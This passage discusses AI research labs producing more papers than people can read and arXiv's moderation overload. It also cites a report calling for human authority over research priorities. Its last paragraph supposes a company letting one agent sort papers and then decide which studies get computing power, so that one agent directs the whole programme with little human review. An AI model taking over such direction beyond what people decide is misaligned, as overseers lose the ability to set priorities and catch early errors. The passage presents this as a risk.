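Autoscience has the same difficulty with its own papers. "Sometimes we produce more papers than we can even read ourselves," Cowan told R&D World. He expects that some research may soon build on work no person has read. An early mistake could then spread through many later studies before anyone examined it.

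The problem has already reached the archives that human researchers use. Xataka's *El mayor repositorio científico del mundo ha colapsado tras recibir 40.000 pre-prints* (2026) reports that arXiv received 40,363 submissions in September 2026 and has between 150 and 300 volunteer moderators, which works out to at least 135 papers per volunteer. The archive now limits each submitter to two papers a month. That limit is meant for human submitters, and a laboratory with a thousand agents would need another way to decide which papers to release.

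*Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (2026) argues that scientific institutions developed around human abilities and limits and may not work for agents. It calls for legitimate human authority over research priorities and acceptable risks.

That authority could weaken when the papers are sorted. A company with more papers than its staff can read has good reason to let an agent read them and recommend a few. If people mostly follow the recommendations, the company may save more time by letting the same agent decide which studies get computing power next. The research agents would still be separate, but one agent would direct the whole programme.
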